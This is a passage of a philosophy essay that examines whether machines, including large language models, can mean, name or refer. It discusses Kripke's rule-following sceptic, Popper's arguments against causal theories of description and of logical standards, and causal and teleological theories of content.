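The parity reply defeats only one way of separating people from machines, and there may be others. And if people and machines are on a par because neither Jones nor the machine understands "plus", the reply is little help to anyone who hopes that machines do understand it.

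### Kripke's sceptical solution

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and on Wittgenstein's behalf he proposed a "sceptical solution". The solution is to concede that no fact about Jones of the kind the sceptic wants makes it true that she means addition, and then to ask when other people are entitled to say that she does.

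Roughly, other people are entitled to say that Jones means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially for simple sums, and if her mistakes look like failed attempts at the same procedure. Answering 115 to 68 + 57 would be such a mistake, because she would only have forgotten to carry, but answering 5 wouldn't. Sorting people this way is useful because, for example, a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does. Kripke thought the solution required a community, since Jones on her own has nothing to check her answers against except what seems right to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* mention a 2024 interpretation by Arif Ahmed that doesn't require a community.

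Many philosophers think the solution undermines itself. People can apply the test of agreement correctly or incorrectly, so something has to settle what the test requires, and the sceptic has argued that nothing could. Searle asked how anyone knows that by "agreement" they mean agreement and not "quagreement". The community can't settle the enormous sums either, because none of its members can do them.

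Feser attacks a similar idea that Dillard took from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, that people count as meaning what we mean as long as what they say doesn't provoke blank stares. Beginners in logic stare blankly at valid arguments like "either 2 + 2 = 5 or the sky is blue; 2 + 2 isn't 5; so the sky is blue", and many of them accept fallacies like "rain makes the streets wet; the streets are wet; so it rained".

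In the philosopher George Wilson's gentler reading of Kripke, there are facts about meaning, but people don't create them by attaching a word in advance to a function that settles every case. What they mean is settled only over time. Wilson avoids the charge of denying all facts about meaning, but critics reply that the sceptic can raise the same doubts about his facts.

### Could an AI system be a member?

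If Kripke's solution works, whether a machine means addition depends on whether it can belong to a community like Jones's. Taken literally, Kripke's condition would admit the machine, because it concerns answers and mistakes, not neurons. A chatbot that answers 125, shows how it carried digits as people do and revises its answer when someone points out a mistake gives a customer much the same reason to rely on it as a grocer does. People also accept that children mean addition without first finding out what happens in their heads.

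But a pocket calculator also gives 125, and hardly anyone thinks it means addition, so people must want more than matching answers. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) gives an account of what is missing, based partly on the American philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that meaning depends on giving and asking for reasons. A person who asserts something takes on a commitment. Others can challenge it, and if she can't defend it, she may lose her standing to make such claims. Fenoglio argues that when people use a language model, they alone decide whether its output is correct and answer for what happens if they rely on it. On this account, a more capable model wouldn't change the situation, because models lack a position among speakers, not an ability. Even a model that reported accurately on its own internal states wouldn't thereby be committed to anything.

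Fenoglio also discusses several writers with related views. O'Connor concluded that behaviour alone can't settle whether language models are fellow participants in our practices, and Mollema saw describing the models in psychological terms as a temptation that Wittgenstein's ideas don't support.

Fenoglio's conditions are plausible conditions for responsibility, but it is doubtful that meaning depends on them. A hermit who works out 68 + 57 in her head and dies a minute later never has to answer to anyone for the result, but she still meant addition. Fenoglio could reply that she learned to add among people who held her to account. But then meaning depends on a history of correction, and a trained model has something like that. Requiring members of a community to correct others as well wouldn't clearly exclude models either, since people ask models to check arithmetic and change their own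 answers as a result.

Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the position it now lacks. This concession is important because, if people confer the position, the obstacle is how they have arranged things, not what the machine is made of. It also makes membership look like the wrong test of understanding, since people couldn't make a pocket calculator grasp addition by agreeing to treat it as a colleague. And if ten thousand copies of one model agreed with each other that 68 + 57 is 5, we couldn't use Kripke's condition to decide whether to judge them by their community or by ours.

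### Meaning as a basic fact

The remaining possibility is that Jones means addition and that this fact doesn't consist in facts of any other kind. Kripke called this view desperate, but Boghossian argues that the only alternative is that what people mean is indeterminate, because natural facts alone don't settle it.

One of his arguments is about explanation. Suppose Jones sees "68 + 57" and is ready to say 125, but keeps quiet. She is ready to say it partly because she means addition by "plus". If meaning addition were simply her disposition to give such answers, that disposition would have to be part of its own explanation.

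Another argument uses a function that differs from addition only for numbers too large for any human to take in. Jones's dispositions fit both functions. If they nevertheless determine that she means addition, then anyone with the same dispositions also means addition, and a person would need different dispositions to mean the other function. Those dispositions could differ from Jones's only for numbers that people can take in, and for those numbers the two functions give the same answers. The person would therefore have to mean the other function by getting it wrong, which is absurd. It follows that no human could mean that function by an undefined word, and Boghossian thinks this needs an explanation. Lewis would say that addition is more natural, but Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both properties and arithmetical functions.

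The philosopher Scott Soames objected that Kripke had used "determine" in two senses. Some facts determine another if we can deduce it from them, or if they make it necessary. Nobody can deduce from the meaning of "water" that water is H2O, yet water couldn't have been anything else. Perhaps physical facts likewise make it necessary that Jones means addition, even though nobody could deduce it from them. Boghossian agrees that Kripke missed the distinction but doubts that it solves the problem. When a photographer says "Stand over there!", it is implausible that the words pick out one perfectly exact boundary, because nothing about the photographer or the surroundings could have selected it. The facts about Jones's dispositions seem just as inadequate for selecting addition.

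Feser tries to make basic meanings less mysterious. A written word is a mark with a meaning attached, so we can always ask why it has that meaning and not another. If every sign were like that, each would need another to interpret it, without end. So some signs must be nothing but their meanings, and Feser thinks concepts are such signs. This is a reason to believe interpretation stops somewhere, but it leaves open what sort of thing can have concepts.

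If meaning is basic, nobody can discover whether a machine means anything just by listing physical facts about it. The same is true of other people, and Dillard complained that Ross had opened an unbridgeable gulf between thinking and behaviour. Feser replied that every theory of mind faces this problem. People usually deal with it by noticing that others resemble them in body and behaviour. This makes a much stronger case that another person means something than that a language model does, but it doesn't rule out that the model does too.

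Boghossian's argument also seems to imply that, if meaning is determinate and natural facts don't fix it, two computers could be identical down to the last atom, yet one could mean addition by "plus" while the other meant nothing. Someone who finds this unbelievable could propose laws of nature that connect meaning with certain physical arrangements, but would then have to say whether those laws apply only to neurons.

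## Popper's argument that naming and describing are not causal

Almost thirty years before Kripke asked what makes it true that Jones means addition by "plus", Karl Popper asked a similar question about a simpler word, the name of a cat. In December 1952 Popper wrote to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had just published a book on how the brain sorts sensations. *Hayek, Popper, and the Causal Theory of the Mind* (2013) quotes the letter, in which Popper said he could show that "a causal theory of the mind cannot be true". He then narrowed the claim, saying he thought he could rule out a causal theory of human language but not one of perception. He published the argument the following year in a short paper, *Language and the Body-Mind Problem* (1953).

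Popper argued against any theory that explains what people do with words entirely by physical causes and effects. His argument matters to computationalists because physical causes produce everything a computer does. If no chain of causes can amount to naming a cat, no computer can name one just by running a program.

### Four functions of language

Popper distinguished four things that people do with language. Suppose a station-master calls out to a signalman that the train is leaving.

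| Function | What the speaker does | The station-master's call |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive | Shows an inner state | His voice shows that he is in a hurry |
| Signalling | Prompts a reaction | The signalman reaches for a lever |
| Descriptive | States something true or false | The call is true only if the train is leaving |
| Argumentative | Gives reasons for or against a view | "It must be leaving, because the guard has blown his whistle" |

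The German psychologist Karl Bühler had already distinguished three functions of language, namely expression, signalling and description, and Popper added argument. Each function in the table requires the ones above it. A yelp can express pain and warn others without describing anything, but anyone who describes a train also expresses something.

Popper claimed that a causal theory can explain only expression and signalling. It can explain these because an expression is an effect of the speaker's state and a signal is a cause of the hearer's reaction. A description, however, can be false, and it can be about something miles away. Popper held that people describe only if they speak intentionally about something, and that two people can behave in exactly the same way although only one of them is describing. A signalman could also understand a message perfectly and behave as if he had misunderstood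 it.

Computationalists can accept most of this, since Putnam made a similar point with the two paralysed animals. But they will say that the station-master's intention itself consists of causes and effects inside him, and Popper needed an argument against that.

### The thermometer and the talking machine

A thermometer on the wall expresses its own state and signals the temperature to anyone who looks at it. Popper concluded that it does not describe anything, even though it may seem to describe the room. He pointed out that we hold its maker, not the thermometer, responsible for the description. People use a thermometer to describe things, as they use a pen.

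Popper expected the objection that a thermometer is too simple, so he imagined a machine with a lens and a voice that says "cat" when a cat appears in front of it, "dog" for a dog, and sometimes "I don't know". It could seem more human if it spoke only when asked a question and sometimes answered that it was getting tired and wanted to be left alone. Popper was willing to assume that "machines can be constructed to any behaviouristic specification", so a chatbot's fluent conversation doesn't refute him. He thought that even a man would not be describing if someone had merely conditioned him to make the sounds "cat" and "dog".

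Some philosophers would answer that there is no difference between the machine and someone who describes if no observation can distinguish them. Popper replied with the example of two pound notes that are physically identical, down to the serial number. At least one of them is probably a forgery, and it doesn't become genuine because the forger did a perfect job or because every trace of the forgery has disappeared. This is a good reply to a behaviourist. However, a note is genuine because of its history, and a history can consist of causes and effects. The example therefore doesn't support Popper against a theory like Millikan's, on which a state's history helps determine what it is about.

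Popper denied that the talking machine describes anything, on the grounds that we can find out how it works. Someone who had never come across a radio might think it was arguing, but taking it apart would correct the mistake. If a machine behaved like a person and we didn't understand its mechanism, Popper thought we might well wonder whether it had a mind and whether we should avoid causing it pain. But he thought that once we knew completely how it was built, how to copy it and who designed it, we would see that it was no different in kind from a watch.

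Nobody has that sort of knowledge of a large language model. Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that such models have fairly simple mathematical descriptions and that researchers can in principle examine every parameter, but that the size of the models and their training data makes it hard to work out how they work inside. Engineers can copy a model exactly without knowing why it gave a particular answer. If we take Popper's remark about the unfamiliar machine literally, we should still be wondering whether language models have minds.

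Popper could reply that his argument holds whenever there is only a mechanism, whether or not anyone has understood it. He surely should, since whether a machine has a mind can't depend on whether an engineer has finished studying it. But then the argument could apply to people too. If neuroscientists one day traced every physical cause of the station-master's words, it would follow that he had never described the train. Popper would deny that they could, because he believed that people who act on a logical relationship start physical chains of events that have no sufficient physical cause. If that is true, it is enough to distinguish people from machines, and the thermometer example isn't needed.

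The comparison with the thermometer also depends on a maker who is responsible for the description. The maker of a thermometer in a sense chose every reading by choosing the scale, but nobody chose the sentences that a language model produces. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, contrast such a model with a photocopier. A photocopied letter means what its author meant, but most of a model's sentences are new, so no particular person has ever meant them. The model's developers may be liable for the consequences of a false sentence without being its authors. Popper therefore can't simply credit the description to somebody else, though this doesn't show that the model is describing anything.

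Popper also assumed he knew what an inspection of the mechanism would reveal. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. They found patterns of activity in it that corresponded to the discs on the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when they altered this activity to correspond to a white disc in place of a black one, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the original one.

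Taking a radio apart reveals nothing like Othello-GPT's internal states. But the metal coil in a dial thermometer also tracks something outside it, and bending the coil changes the reading. To decide whether Othello-GPT's states are about a board, we need to know what makes any physical state about anything. Popper had a further argument that no causal account of this could succeed.

### The machine that says "Mike"

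Popper considered naming the simplest kind of description. He imagined a machine that says "Mike" every time a ginger cat appears in front of its lens. Someone who thinks naming is causal might say that the machine names the cat, and that the naming is the chain of causes running from the cat, through the lens and the circuits, to the sound "Mike".

But the chain doesn't begin with Mike. Before he appeared, the machine had to be in a state of readiness to respond to him, and that state had causes too. Nor does the chain end with the word, since the machine is in some further state afterwards. We could even count only the last part of the sound, "Ike", as the name. Popper concluded that the cat and the word are the two ends of the chain only because we interpret them that way. His argument has four steps:

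1. If naming were a causal relation, something in the physical situation would make the cat and the word its two ends.
2. Nothing in the physical situation does so; only our interpretation does.
3. Therefore naming isn't a causal relation.
4. Since naming is the simplest case of describing, no causal theory can explain describing or arguing either.

Popper argues that naming requires the speaker to know that "Mike" is by convention the cat's name and to intend to use it as a name, and that a causal model leaves out both.

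In *Some brief arguments for dualism, Part V*, Feser (2008) develops the argument with a longer causal chain. Someone flips a light switch, and current flows to a lamp. Light from the lamp bounces off a cat on a mat and reaches an observer, whose neurons fire. She fetches some milk for the cat, drops the bottle and cuts her ankle. A causal theorist who says that a certain brain process is about the cat must explain why it is not about the switch, or about a particle of light halfway between the cat and her eye. People single out the cat because they are interested in cats and not in single particles of light. Explaining thought by a chain whose ends depend on people's interests would be circular, because being interested in something is already a way of thinking about it. Feser notes that Putnam later published a similar argument, apparently without knowing of Popper's.

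Popper's argument is less conclusive than it looks, because two things can be objectively related without being the ends of a chain. Jones's maternal grandmother had ancestors, and Jones may have children, so the line of descent neither begins with her nor ends with Jones. She is still Jones's grandmother, and that fact doesn't depend on anyone's interests. A causal theorist can likewise point to some definite relation that holds between the cat and the word but not between the lamp and the word. The difficulty is saying which relation that is and why it, rather than any other, should count as naming.

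The argument also seems to prove more than Popper wanted. Seeing Mike involves the same chain as naming him, up to the point where somebody speaks. If only interpretation can make the cat the beginning of the chain, it is hard to see how a causal theory of perception could be true. Yet Popper had told Hayek that he couldn't rule out such a theory.

Popper's example has another problem, which he didn't mention. The machine says "Mike" to every ginger cat. If the neighbours also have a ginger cat, nothing in the machine makes "Mike" the name of Popper's cat, or even a name rather than a word for ginger cats. A causal theory of naming therefore has to pick out the right thing at the right point in the causal chain and explain what else the word applies to.

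### Sellars's criticism

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars accepted Popper's claim about naming but rejected his conclusion. In *A Note on Popper's Argument for Dualism* (1954), he agreed that nobody can define "this word is about that cat" in purely causal terms. But he argued that this supports dualism, the view that minds are something over and above bodies, only if the sentence describes something, as "The moon is round" does. Sellars compared it with "We ought to fulfil our undertakings", which doesn't describe the world in that way, even though people may answer "That's a fact". He thought that statements about meaning also do something other than describe. Someone who says that the German word "Katze" means cat is showing English speakers how to use "Katze" by giving them a word with the same use.

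In *A Note on the Body-Mind Problem* (1955), Popper replied that he had never argued from definability. He thought such arguments were nearly always irrelevant, since people can legitimately use terms they can't define. He had claimed instead that no physical theory could explain describing and arguing, and he still held this view. He also agreed that a statement about what an expression refers to is usually not a description, though he thought it sometimes is, for example when someone says that a lecture was about probability.

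Popper was right about his own paper, since the argument about Mike doesn't mention definitions. But his agreement with Sellars creates a difficulty for him. A physical theory of promising isn't meant to describe why people ought to keep their promises, so nobody faults it for failing to explain this. Similarly, if calling "Mike" the cat's name doesn't usually describe a relation between the name and the cat, a causal theory without that relation may not be missing anything. Popper accepted that Sellars's view was relevant to his thesis, but he didn't answer this point.

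If Sellars was right, we can decide whether a machine's "Mike" names the cat by asking whether the machine uses the word as people do, without looking for the ends of a causal chain. A functionalist would welcome that question, because it concerns how the machine is organised.

### Dretske, Fodor and Millikan on finding the cat

Since the 1970s, several philosophers have tried to specify the causal relation that makes a thought or word be about one thing rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces these theories to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. One of his examples was a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both of them, but it is a picture of Judy because she played the right part in producing it. Causal theorists have been trying to explain what "the right part" means ever since.

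The American philosopher Fred Dretske started from the idea that one thing can carry information about another. The rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age, because in normal conditions a tree wouldn't have twelve rings unless it had lived for twelve years. Dretske used this idea to explain how an inner state can be about a cat rather than the image of it on the eye. The image changes when the cat turns round or walks into the shade, but an observer can recognise the cat each time and go into the same inner state. That state carries the information that there is a cat, but not that any particular image has reached the eye.

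But the state does carry the information that one of a large range of images has reached the eye, and someone could insist that it is about the whole range. Mistakes are also a problem for Dretske. If a fox in poor light puts the observer into the same state, the state guarantees only that there is a cat or a fox. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, and it resembles Boghossian's example of the horsey-looking cow. Dretske at first suggested that a state means whatever it carried information about while the creature was learning to use it. But a fox might have produced the same state during that period if one had walked past, so it is unclear why the state's meaning excludes foxes. Dretske later relied more on the state's function.

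Fodor's own solution is called asymmetric dependence. Foxes make people say "cat" only because cats do. If cats stopped having this effect, foxes would stop too, since nobody would have reason to confuse them with cats. But if people learned to recognise foxes better, cats would still make them say "cat". The link between foxes and the word therefore depends on the link between cats and the word, but not the other way round. Fodor concluded that "cat" means cat and that people who apply it to foxes are mistaken.

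This deals with foxes, but it has trouble with the images that come between cats and the word. Cats affect what people say only through the light that reaches people's eyes. If all cat-like images stopped producing the word, cats would stop producing it too, so on this account "cat" should mean the images. Fodor answered that there is no fixed list of such images, because people can learn to recognise cats from new evidence, such as a scratched sofa. This is plausible for people but less so for Popper's machine, which has one lens and learns nothing, so the images that make it respond "Mike" do form a fixed list. Fodor also has to explain why the dependence runs in one direction. He cannot do this by saying that people use "cat" for foxes only because they mean cats by it, since that would assume what he was trying to explain.

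Ruth Millikan, whose theory of biological purposes bears on Kripke's puzzle, looked at the end of the causal chain, where something uses the signal. Beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers dive. The slap may follow a smell, a sound or a moving shadow, but Millikan took it to be about danger because diving helps only if there is danger. Similarly, suppose a brain state makes a mouse run for its hole. Running has saved mice when a cat was nearby, but it did them no good when there was only a cat-like pattern of light on the retina. The state is therefore about the cat and not about the light, the lamp or the switch, although these also helped to cause it.

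This seems to me the strongest answer to Popper, because it gives a reason for choosing the cat that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

 

Feser replies that evolutionary accounts also have to pick out the beginning and end of a causal chain without appealing to anyone's interests, and that they can't do so unless nature has goals, as Aristotle thought. In a 2011 chapter, he concluded that no causal theorist had yet answered Popper. But a mouse gains nothing by running from a trick of the light, however anyone describes the chain.

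It is harder to determine exactly what the state is about on Millikan's theory. Mice that ran from cats were also running from predators and from ginger, furry things with teeth, and their history doesn't clearly favour one of these descriptions. Naming a particular cat is harder still. Suppose engineers train a machine to open a cat flap for Mike, and correct it whenever it lets in the neighbours' cat. Opening the flap then succeeds only if Mike is there, which is some reason to say that the state that opens it is about Mike. Popper's own machine has no such training and doesn't use the word "Mike" for anything, so the word has only derived meaning.

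The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers haven't agreed on how to separate the causes that fix what a state is about from those that don't. Still, these theories have made Popper's conclusion much harder to accept. He claimed that nothing physical could favour the cat over the other links in the chain, and the mouse is a good counterexample.

### Do a language model's vectors refer to anything?

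Popper's machine had a lens, but a language model trained only on text has no contact with cats except through what people have written about them. It converts each word or part of a word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and calculates with these vectors to predict what comes next. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors could refer to things in the world or get their meaning only from people who read the output.

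A thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller makes the case against reference intuitive. A clever octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways on neighbouring islands, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and sends its own replies. It has never seen a coconut, so its word "coconut" seems to refer to nothing, even if the castaways never notice the change.

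Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving the octopus pictures of coconuts would not be enough, because connecting words with pictures, other words or a database only connects one representation with another. One of those representations must still be connected with coconuts. Drawing on theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, they propose that this connection requires an inner state that carries information about the thing and was selected, by evolution or learning, because it carried that information.

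They think models meet the information requirement indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because they have heard of it from others. Similarly, a model's training text comes from people who have dealt with the world or heard from others who have.

The selection requirement is harder to meet, because predicting the next word correctly depends only on words. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on a later stage of training, in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm makes the preferred kind more likely. If the judges prefer true answers, success depends on how the world is. Training then keeps inner states that help the model give true answers by carrying information about the world. A model with such states can still make mistakes about uranium, as people can.

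But Popper could again ask why the model's states are about uranium and not about the judges' beliefs. Facts about uranium affect those beliefs, which affect the judges' choices, which in turn affect the model. If the judges all believe a common myth about uranium, the training will favour the myth, just as the misprinted sum taught a network to answer 13. The answer to Popper's question is clearer if the training checks the model's output against something other than opinion, for instance by running a program that the model has written.

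Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough, citing Othello-GPT. Its states corresponded to the board because that helped it predict moves. This is good evidence that a network can come to track something nobody showed it. It is weaker evidence of reference to the world, because the moves alone determine the position on the board, whether or not anyone played the game with real discs.

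The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that models were already impressive without this comparatively marginal stage of training, so it would be odd if that stage made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. Schüle also doubts that it changes much about how a model represents language. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from referring to things, since even quite simple animals have states about their surroundings. This is a fair reply to Grindrod, but it implies that two models with almost the same parameters could differ in whether their words refer.

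Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose randomly chosen parameters happen to match those of a trained one. It would produce the same sentences, but on their theory none of its states would refer to anything until it had some training of its own. This is a version of the philosopher Donald Davidson's story about Swampman, a perfect copy of a person that appears by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) counts Swampman among the most influential challenges to theories that tie content to function. Many people find it incredible that the copy's thoughts would be about nothing. Popper could not consistently make this objection, because his forged banknote also differs from a genuine one only in its history.

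Other philosophers think that a model's words can refer without any special training. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) summarises an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that the words in a model's training text are more than bare shapes because they already have a history of use. The history of "Peano", for example, leads back to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Steffen Koch has developed this idea using Kripke's own theory of names, on which a name keeps its reference as it passes from speaker to speaker. The theory explains how someone who knows almost nothing about Peano can still talk about him. However, Kripke thought that people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same person as those they learned it from. Popper had asked for much the same kind of intention, and it is doubtful whether a model intends anything.

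Rhee accepts that reference can be passed on through text but thinks it involves more than a link between a word and a thing. People judge whether someone is referring to Paris by whether they can distinguish it from Paris, Texas, answer questions about it and accept corrections. Rhee suggests that training turns the traces of such practices in human language into stable numerical relations, which may give models a derivative kind of reference, though not the human kind. Learning a word from other people isn't enough to make reference derivative, however. Jones also learned "uranium" from others, but what she now means by it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets her.

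Some critics reject the whole approach. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, holds that contact with the world is an achievement of organisms to which things matter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a match between a model's inner states and the world doesn't show that those states represent the world. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's later summary of their paper again raised Popper's example of a thermometer, whose reading matches the temperature even though the thermometer doesn't understand it. Another reader asked how a model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which engineers also adjust until it works well.

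Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree with Popper about understanding. They say they aren't claiming that models understand language, and they compare the models' states with cells in the visual cortex that represent edges without understanding what an edge is. If they are right, a model's states could be about cats even though the model never does what Popper called describing, which requires knowing what a word stands for and intending to use it that way. Their theory also implies that a camera or a robot's body doesn't help a system refer to anything unless training connects it with success in the world, so Popper's machine may fail to name Mike even though it has a lens. A model can have states that refer to cats without having a lens at all.

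None of these theories applies easily to a word like "plus". Addition, unlike a cat, doesn't cause anything to happen, and Popper said that abstract relations in general have no causal model. A promising alternative for "and" and "not" is to identify their meaning with their role in reasoning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) notes that this kind of theory suits logical words best, because they don't refer to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model could learn such words from text alone, so the octopus might mean something by "and" long before it meant anything by "coconut".

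## Popper's argument from the standards of logic

The reasoning people give for a view can be valid or invalid, but a chain of causes can't be either. Popper repaired an older argument by the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and concluded from it that nobody who believes only in physical things can account for this difference.

### Chemistry and logic

Haldane explained in *The Inequality of Man* (1932) why he did not accept materialism, the view that only physical things exist. If his opinions came from chemical processes in his brain, he wrote, they were "determined by the laws of chemistry, not those of logic". He would then have no good reason to hold any of them, so if materialism were true, nobody could know it.

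Haldane thought it wasn't enough for a materialist to answer that true beliefs help people to survive, because illusions could do that too. His example was transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ. Between about 1400 and 1550, his ancestors risked being burned at the stake if they didn't believe it. During the next century, disbelief had a similar survival value. But if the doctrine was true before the Reformation, it was still true after Luther and Calvin.

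Popper replied in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism*, a section of *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), his book with the neuroscientist John Eccles. He traced the argument to Epicurus, who had used a version of it against the view that everything happens of necessity. Popper thought Haldane's version failed because a computer can work in full accordance with the laws of logic even if the laws of physics determine everything it does.

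Haldane had treated the laws of chemistry and the laws of logic as competitors. A train always obeys the laws of mechanics, which determine when it will arrive, and it may also keep to a timetable, which specifies when it should arrive. Similarly, chemistry might determine which thought comes next in Haldane's brain, while logic determines whether that thought follows from the ones before.

Haldane changed his mind too. In *Why I am a Materialist* (1940), he recalled wondering what could guarantee that thoughts produced by chemistry were logical, and credited Friedrich Engels and Lenin with solving his difficulties. In *Haldane vs. Haldane* (2023), the philosopher Victor Reppert points out that this essay doesn't rebut the earlier argument. Haldane did that only in 1954, in "I Repent an Error", after the Christian writer C. S. Lewis had quoted a 1927 version of the argument in *Miracles*.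 According to a summary that Reppert quotes, Haldane gave the same reply there as Popper, that computers obey the laws of physics and of logic at once, and that we can compare the brain to a computer.

### Mistakes and standards

Popper agreed with this reply but thought part of Haldane's argument survived it. He presented his revised version as a dialogue between a physicalist, or materialist, and an interactionist, who believes that mind and body affect each other and speaks for Popper.

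The interactionist points out that computers obey the laws of logic because people used a lot of logic to design them. The physicalist replies that natural selection has shaped brains to reason, and that teachers work on pupils in roughly the way designers work on computers. The interactionist then notes that computers and brains both make mistakes, and asks what standard they fail to meet when they do, since a mistake is a failure to meet some standard.

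The physicalist suggests other computers, other brains and logic books as the standard, but all of these can contain mistakes. The physicalist then suggests that the standard may be whatever nearly all logicians are disposed to accept. The interactionist asks whether logicians accept a principle because it is valid, or it is valid because they accept it. The physicalist admits that the first answer is the obvious one but can't give it, because it would mean that some standards aren't physical.

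Popper thought standards of logic belonged to what he called World 3. In *Three Worlds*, Popper (1978) distinguished World 1, which contains physical things, from World 2, which contains experiences, and World 3, which contains the products of human minds, such as theories, languages and symphonies. A paperback of *Hamlet* belongs to World 1, while the play itself, which is the same in every edition however much the books differ physically, belongs to World 3.

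The revised argument has seven steps:

1. Computers and brains sometimes make logical mistakes.
2. A logical mistake is a failure to meet a standard of logic.
3. That standard can't be a physical object or a brain's disposition, because these can be mistaken too.
4. Therefore standards of logic are abstract.
5. Materialists deny that there are abstract things, so they can't appeal to these standards.
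6. Anyone who claims that rational argument supports a theory is appealing to standards of logic.
7. Therefore materialists can't claim that rational argument supports materialism.

Popper's conclusion is more limited than Haldane's. He claimed only that materialists have no right to say that rational argument supports materialism, since from their point of view the standards of argument are an illusion or "at least an ideology". He wrote that he did not claim to have refuted materialism and that it might be true.

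### Two proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that accepts a line of a proof only if it follows from earlier ones. Mathematicians use such programs to check long proofs, including some written by AI systems. Suppose two checkers are alike except for one bit of memory.

When either checker reads a line of the form "if P then Q", it stores P and Q separately and compares them with the other premise and the conclusion. In the sound checker, the bit is 0, and the other premise has to match P and the conclusion Q, so the checker accepts modus ponens. In the faulty checker, the bit has flipped to 1, and the other premise has to match Q and the conclusion P, so the checker accepts "if P then Q; Q; so P".

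| Inference | Sound checker | Faulty checker |
|---|---|---|
| If 8 is divisible by 4, then 8 is even; 8 is divisible by 4; so 8 is even | Accepts | Rejects |
| If 6 is divisible by 4, then 6 is even; 6 is even; so 6 is divisible by 4 | Rejects | Accepts |

Comparing the machines would show that they disagreed, but not which was wrong. Buying more machines wouldn't help if the factory had made a thousand with the same fault. The number 6 shows that the faulty checker is wrong, because 6 is even but not divisible by 4. Popper held that an inference is valid if and only if it has no counterexample, meaning an inference of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion. The inference about 6 is a counterexample to the faulty checker's rule, and would still be one if every machine and every logician accepted the rule.

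A whole community of logicians can miss a logical mistake. Popper's example was a book by Gottlob Frege on the foundations of arithmetic. Part of it was already in print when a letter from Bertrand Russell led Frege to discover a contradiction in his system. The contradiction had been there for years, even though no one had been in a brain state that disposed them to point it out.

Still, physical objects can sometimes serve as standards. From 1889 to 1960, a metal bar kept near Paris defined the metre, so it would have been odd to say the bar was the wrong length. The physicalist in Popper's dialogue suggests something like choosing one proof checker and letting "valid" mean "accepted by that machine". The interactionist answers that the machine may break down. That matters because a faulty checker can lead people to false conclusions, whereas a shrunken bar would only have given them an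 inconvenient unit of length. If the chosen checker's bit flips, people who trust it will conclude that 6 is divisible by 4, which is false whatever they mean by "valid".

Kripke's point that a machine malfunctions only relative to a program doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose somebody built the faulty checker to show logic students what bad reasoning looks like. It would then be working as intended, but its rule would still be invalid. So even if Millikan is right that a brain's history can determine what counts as a malfunction, this doesn't explain what makes an inference invalid.

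### Useful habits

The physicalist tries again, borrowing from the American philosopher William James, and suggests that a true theory is just a useful one and a valid inference is a useful inference.

Popper replied that truths needn't be useful. "1 = 1" is true and follows validly from any theory, however useful, but it gives nobody any information. So valid inferences always preserve truth but don't always preserve usefulness. Popper also argued that physicalists can't defend logic by saying that the whole system is useful even if some inferences aren't, because logic is an abstract system and physicalists deny that abstract systems exist.

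That answer is hasty, because the physicalist can say that the habit of reasoning validly is useful, and a habit can be a state of the brain. Looking before crossing the road is likewise a useful habit, even though most of the time no car is coming.

A better reason not to identify validity with usefulness is that an inference can be useful but invalid. Suppose birds always fall silent when a leopard is near. A monkey that runs up a tree whenever the birds fall silent is, in effect, using the faulty checker's rule: if there is a leopard, the birds are silent; the birds are silent; so there is a leopard. Sometimes the birds are silent for another reason, and the monkey climbs for nothing. But climbing takes little effort and a leopard could kill the monkey, so natural selection could easily favour the habit. Popper therefore seems right that standards of logic are neither physical objects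 nor useful habits.

### The same logic in different machines

Popper had another reason for denying that these standards are physical. Two computers can differ physically as much as we like and still follow the same standards of logic, or differ as little as we like while only one of them follows those standards. He concluded that working logically isn't a purely physical property of a computer, though he agreed that it is based on physical properties.

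The two proof checkers illustrate the tiny difference, but that difference doesn't support Popper's conclusion, because small causes often have large effects. Filing a fraction of a millimetre off a key can stop it opening a door, and nobody thinks that opening a door is more than a physical process.

Popper's other observation is stronger. Someone could build a sound proof checker from silicon chips, brass gears or clerks passing notes, and the three checkers would share no obvious physical property.

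But Popper's observation is multiple realisability, which Putnam used as a premise in arguing that pain is a matter of organisation. A functionalist will say that following modus ponens is a matter of organisation too. The observation counts against the view that logical properties are identical with physical ones, which an identity theorist might hold, but computationalists agree with it. Popper added that the same is true of practically all the properties that matter in a computer, which is roughly what computationalists say to explain why psychology isn't a branch of physics.

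### Abstract standards and physical reasoners

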